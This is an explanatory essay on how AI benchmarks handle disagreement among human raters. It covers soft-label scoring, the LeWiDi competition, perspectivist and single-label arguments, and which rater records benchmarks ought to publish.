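For the comment that three of five raters called toxic, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 70% has a distance of |0.7 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.2. A model that is certain the comment is toxic has a distance of 0.8, and one that is certain it is not toxic has a distance of 1.2. The first two models would have the same accuracy against the majority label.

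The score is hard to interpret when each item has few raters. Suppose 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, and a model predicts exactly 60%. The prediction's average distance from the votes of five randomly chosen people would still be 0.33, because five people rarely reproduce the population's split. With 100 raters, it would fall to about 0.08.

With few raters, a model can score better on this distance by exaggerating the majority's share. If 90% of the population would say "toxic", five raters will be unanimous 59% of the time. A model that predicts 100% would have an average distance of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a model that predicts the true 90%. Squaring the differences avoids this problem, since the expected squared error is lowest when the model predicts the population's true share.

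### The Learning with Disagreements competition

The Learning with Disagreements series (LeWiDi) tests whether AI systems can predict how people will disagree. In its third and most recent edition, in 2025, fifteen teams submitted predictions for four text datasets. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict each rater's answer.

The organisers, Leonardelli and colleagues, had scored soft labels with cross-entropy in earlier editions. They replaced it after several of them found, in a 2024 study with other researchers, that it behaved counterintuitively. For example, a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split has a cross-entropy of 0.67 but a Manhattan distance of 0.

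They used Manhattan distance for irony and language inference, and Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with rating scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far a model's probability has to move along the scale to match the raters' answers. In one sarcasm item, somebody says "hi!" and gets the reply "hi". Four people rated the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. A model that puts all its probability on 4 and a model that puts it all on 6 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, since no rater chose either number. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, so the model with the closer guess gets the better score.

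The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower is better throughout, but the soft-label figures are not comparable across datasets.

| Dataset | Raters in the pool | Soft labels: best system | Soft labels: baseline | Individual answers: best system | Individual answers: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
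| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Language inference | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony results show how hard it can be to predict one person's judgement. The best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline. Irony items averaged about five raters, so some of the best system's soft-label distance of 0.422 probably comes from the small number of votes.

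Systems did much better on the two datasets with only four raters. Those raters had also explained their answers, and the leading systems used the explanations. An explanation can reveal the label, so a system without access to explanations might do worse.

The top three systems overall predicted individual raters' answers, then combined them into soft labels. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model examples of each rater's earlier answers. These examples improved its predictions considerably, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. This suggests that raters have habits a model can learn. But every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system could predict the answers of new people, and benchmark users will often want to know about people who never rated anything.

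### The perspectivist argument

*Perspectivism* is the view that differences between raters are information to keep. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions. Weak perspectivists collect many judgements but may still reduce them to one label. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgements when they train and test models. Only the strong version conflicts with a single gold label, and the case for it depends on four premises.

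One argument for publishing disagreement is that some items have more than one correct answer. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, compare labelling with translation, where researchers have long accepted that a sentence can have several good translations and have scored systems against more than one. They argue that the same is true of labelling, though to a lesser degree. The comparison works well for a picture that shows two objects or a sentence with two readings. It is weaker for "toxic" and "not toxic", which contradict each other if both raters mean the same thing by "toxic". Both labels can be right if the raters use different definitions, but then the raters have answered two different questions, and the benchmark records their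 answers under one name.

The next premise is that careful people disagree even about tasks that look objective. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. This is good evidence that a majority label can misrepresent the people who voted. The disagreement doesn't imply that an image had several correct diagnoses, since a patient either has a condition or does not. The votes are still worth keeping, because they show how uncertain the diagnosis was.

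Perspectivists also argue that combining votes discards some people's views more often than others'. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument, based on a review of 346 papers selected by keyword and then by reading from 30,897 at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that annotation practices often impose Western norms as if they were universal, and that statistical methods for combining labels wrongly treat differences of outlook as error.

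Two of the review's other findings raise a problem for perspectivists. Workers who fear losing pay often give the answer they think the client wants. Projects also increasingly ask people to check labels suggested by a model, which makes them more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to disagree with it. In both cases, the raw votes would understate the disagreement, so publishing them would not show its full extent.

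The review is better evidence that these problems recur than of how common they are, because it is a thematic analysis and its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which probably favoured critical papers. The reviewers themselves needed a single decision on whether to include each paper, so they required two of three to agree and settled disagreements by discussion.

The last premise is that scores against a single label give a misleading picture of a model. Basile and colleagues argue that removing disagreement may raise scores while hiding what the task is like. The ranking reversals in the invented benchmark with Models A and B show that such scores can mislead, though many real rankings stay the same when the rule changes. Plank found that even among papers introducing methods for learning from human variation, most still tested those methods against single labels.

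These premises support publishing the votes more strongly than they support scoring models against them. The votes help to find mistakes, which is useful even to someone who thinks every item has exactly one correct answer. Scoring a model by how well it reproduces the split makes sense only if the model should be able to predict the split.

### Difficulties for perspectivists

Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism, but they describe several problems that its supporters have not solved. One is how to detect careless raters. Researchers often use agreement for this, but they need another test if disagreement may be legitimate. They can include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or check whether raters give the same answer when asked again. Neither method catches every careless rater, because someone can pass the control items and then rush through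 the hard ones.

Someone also has to decide which disagreements are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limit is much harder to draw for hate speech. Accepting every answer means treating a bigoted reading as one more perspective, but excluding any answer requires a reason. Perspectivists therefore have to take a position on which judgements are defensible, although they can state it openly. They must also decide whether to give every rater's view equal weight, which seems right when a community sets its own norms but wrong when the question requires medical training.

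Another difficulty is that most systems have to produce one output. A platform, for example, cannot both remove a comment and leave it up. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a better output sometimes removes the conflict. If one person wants a chatbot's answer to be concise and another wants it to be free of discrimination, one answer can satisfy both. A system could also give each user a different answer, but this could reinforce misinformation that a user already believes.

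Collecting more perspectives also burdens the people who hold them. Members of a minority may have to read large amounts of abuse aimed at them, perhaps for a system that does little to help them. Detailed information about raters makes the labels more useful but threatens the raters' privacy, especially in small groups.

### The case for a single label

Some disagreement is error, and a model should not have to reproduce it. Suppose one of five raters accidentally marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false. A model that gives the statement a probability of 100% has a Manhattan distance of 0.4 from the votes, while one that gives it 80% gets a perfect score of 0. Basile and colleagues oppose two proposals that address this kind of problem. Bowman and Dahl want to find and remove biases and artefacts in the data, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman want to test models only on items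 with high agreement.

Perspectivists can reply that the minority is not always mistaken, so researchers should identify errors by asking the raters. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr NLI (2024) for this purpose and had raters review their own and one another's labels. A label that its own rater rejects is much more likely to be an error than one that was merely outvoted. However, raters can also defend a mistake, and the method requires many judgements. The raters gave 1,933 labels for 500 items and then made 7,732 judgements in the review, a total of 9,665, or about 19 per item. The same number would give three votes each to more than 3,200 items, although VariErr's raters also wrote explanations, which takes longer than voting.

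A single label also suits what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive tasks, such as deciding whether a post breaks a company's policy. A 60–40 split among moderators may only reflect poor training, in which case scoring a model against the split would reward it for reproducing their mistakes.

That is a convincing reason to score models against one label, but not to delete the votes. The company can use split votes to find where its policy needs work. If experts then settle the disputed posts, the published benchmark can include their decision as the gold label alongside the original votes.

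#### Can discussion settle it?

In *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) make the most ambitious defence of a single label. They argue that disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless researchers are deliberately collecting different viewpoints. One of their examples is "missiles explode", which raters had taken to be true of some, most or all missiles. Some missiles do explode, but nearly all of them could, so the guidelines should tell raters whether to judge what missiles do or what they can do.

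Under their procedure, raters first agree on the key concepts and then label the items separately. They compare their answers and look for the cause of each disagreement. Depending on the cause, they clarify an unclear guideline, fill gaps in one another's knowledge, or correct a slip or an inconsistent label. If they still read the text differently, they give their reasons and try to persuade one another. If they change a key definition, they also recheck earlier labels, including those everyone agreed on.

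In one test, researchers judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine contained evidence about his view of knowledge. Kappa rose from about 0.65 to 1 after discussion. Some disagreements came from paragraphs in which Quine described other philosophers' views, so the team added a rule that such paragraphs did not count as evidence. In a second test, on articles about the history of philosophy, the raters attributed their disagreements to the following causes.

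| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent labelling by one rater | 62% |
| Unclear task or guidelines | 21% |
| Different background knowledge | 10% |
| Simple mistakes | 7% |

None of the disagreements turned out to be a difference of interpretation, which is surprising if most disagreement reflects different perspectives. Oortwijn and colleagues suggest that this task needed little interpretation once its terms were clear, so disagreements about offence or blame might have different causes. The raters also settled on these causes during the discussion, and someone who has just lost an argument may find it easier to admit an inconsistency than to keep defending a minority view.

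The final kappa of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure continues until the raters agree or give up. These raters reached agreement, but another team might have agreed on different labels. Some disagreements also remain after discussion. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which experts disagreed about signs of Parkinson's disease in more than half of cases, and structured group deliberation did not completely resolve their disagreement.

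People may also fail to notice that they disagree. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) examines such hidden disagreements in real meetings, including 116 that participants confirmed. Only 18.1% of these were about definitions, and most of the others were about criteria, scope, assumptions or procedure. Agreeing on definitions before labelling would therefore probably miss many misunderstandings, though detailed guidelines and comparing raters' separate labels could catch some. Meetings also differ from annotation, where raters have to write down an answer.

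Oortwijn and colleagues accept that their procedure is poorly suited to crowdsourcing platforms. The procedure seems most useful for small expert benchmarks with a clear purpose. Publishing the labels from before and after the discussion would let readers see how much the discussion changed them, and whether one person won most of the arguments.

#### What more raters cost

Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that using many raters can be too slow or expensive, especially in medicine or for large datasets. They suggest at least 12 raters for a yes/no task if researchers want a statistically significant majority. A benchmark with 12,000 judgements could have 1,000 items with 12 raters each or 4,000 items with three. The larger set would usually be better for measuring majority accuracy, as Korn and Welty found.

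This is an argument against collecting more votes, but it doesn't justify withholding existing ones. Plank asks researchers to release individual labels even if they can only do so for a small part of a dataset. A benchmark could use three raters for most items and 20 for a random sample of 100, which would add only 1,700 judgements. The sample would show roughly how often the majority of three raters differs from the majority of 20.

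### Replacing disputed labels with factual questions

If raters disagree about what a label means, researchers can ask them factual questions and derive the label from the answers by a fixed rule. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small pilot in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*

The benchmark tests whether a language model in a senior role handles other people's material responsibly. In one part, the model acts as a judge and reads the arguments of two lawyers, one of whom misstates a fact about the history of the case, though the record has it right. Raters label the model's ruling according to whether it adopts the error, corrects it, gives the correct fact without mentioning the error, or leaves the point out. In another part, the model writes a report for a parliamentary committee, and raters check whether the report keeps the limits that witnesses placed on their own claims.

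Three people first gave each part ordinary labels, and the results depended heavily on whose labels the researchers used. The table gives their estimates for the whole benchmark. Readers 1 and 2 were the same people in both rows, but Reader 3 was a different person in each.

| Estimated failure rate | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings that adopt the false fact | 4% | 13% | 0% | 1% |
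| Cited claims that lose both limitations | 46% | 14% | 83% | 43% |

Someone who sees only the majority figure of 43% can't tell that one reader's labels imply 14% and another's imply 83%. A conclusion about the models also depended on whose labels were used. Telling models about their duties made them correct the false fact more often according to two readers and the majority, but had no clear effect according to Reader 2, who had departed from the written guidelines.

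For the pilot, the researchers replaced the court labels with questions about what the ruling said. They asked whether the ruling, in its own voice, answered the disputed point with the fact in the record or with the lawyer's version, and whether it identified the lawyer's statement as wrong. For the reports, they asked whether the finding appeared and whether each limitation was still there.

Two new raters answered these questions, and their answers produced the same label for only six of ten rulings (kappa 0.42) and for nine of twelve witness claims (kappa 0.50). So factual questions do not guarantee agreement, even when a fixed rule turns the answers into labels.

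The pilot can't show whether the questions helped. The earlier raters agreed only slightly on the rulings, but they were different people and labelled a different number of items. The pilot also covered only ten rulings. Even in a random sample, six matches out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers deliberately included more of the rare labels.

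A related part of the pilot suggests one reason why factual questions can fail. Two machine learning specialists checked 32 points from reviews of research papers, marking each as accurate, partly accurate, inaccurate, or without a specific claim to check. They agreed on only 14. Most of the differences concerned general statements, which one specialist called accurate and the other considered too vague to check. The question was supposed to be factual, but the specialists still had to decide what counts as a specific claim.

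Answers to narrow questions can also conflict with an overall judgement. Both specialists found more accurate points in a lone dissenter's review than in a majority reviewer's. But when they judged each side as a whole, one considered the majority better supported on all four papers, and the other on three. They had checked the points of only one of the three majority reviewers, so the other two reviews may explain the difference.

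In a similar experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, described by Fleisig and colleagues, people were less likely to say that a norm such as a dress code had been broken than to say that the features it prohibited were present. They may have been thinking about the consequences for the person they were judging. A benchmark that derives violations from factual answers could therefore record more violations than people applying the rule would. For at least some items, its makers should also ask directly whether the rule was broken and compare the results.

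### What a benchmark should publish

Most of the errors described so far are easy to miss in a single score but much easier to find with the right records. Benchmark makers should publish the following:

- The exact question, answer options and instructions. These would expose a label that changed its meaning on the way into the benchmark, as when *Scruples* translated "not the asshole" as "other is wrong".
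- The rater pool, including how the researchers recruited and filtered raters and how many items each person labelled. This would expose a "community" verdict that comes mostly from a few prolific people, or a filter that removed sincere dissenters.
- The raw votes, with codes that link each rater's answers without identifying the person. These would expose narrow majorities that look like settled answers, and results that depend on a few unusually strict raters.
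- The aggregation rule, including how it merges answers and breaks ties. This would expose a winner that another reasonable rule would reject, such as the verdict against a poster whom most commenters had cleared.
- Agreement between individual raters, calculated separately for each label. This would expose a rare label on which raters never agree, even if they agree on 90% of all items.
- Abstentions by raters, by the aggregation rule and by the tested models, counted separately. These would expose missing votes that the researchers treated as consensus, and refusals that disappeared from a model's accuracy.
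- Coverage, next to every score. This would expose a high score that a model earned after the makers had removed the contested items.
- Scores under at least two rules, such as accuracy against the majority and expected agreement with a randomly chosen rater. These would expose a ranking that depends on the choice of rule.
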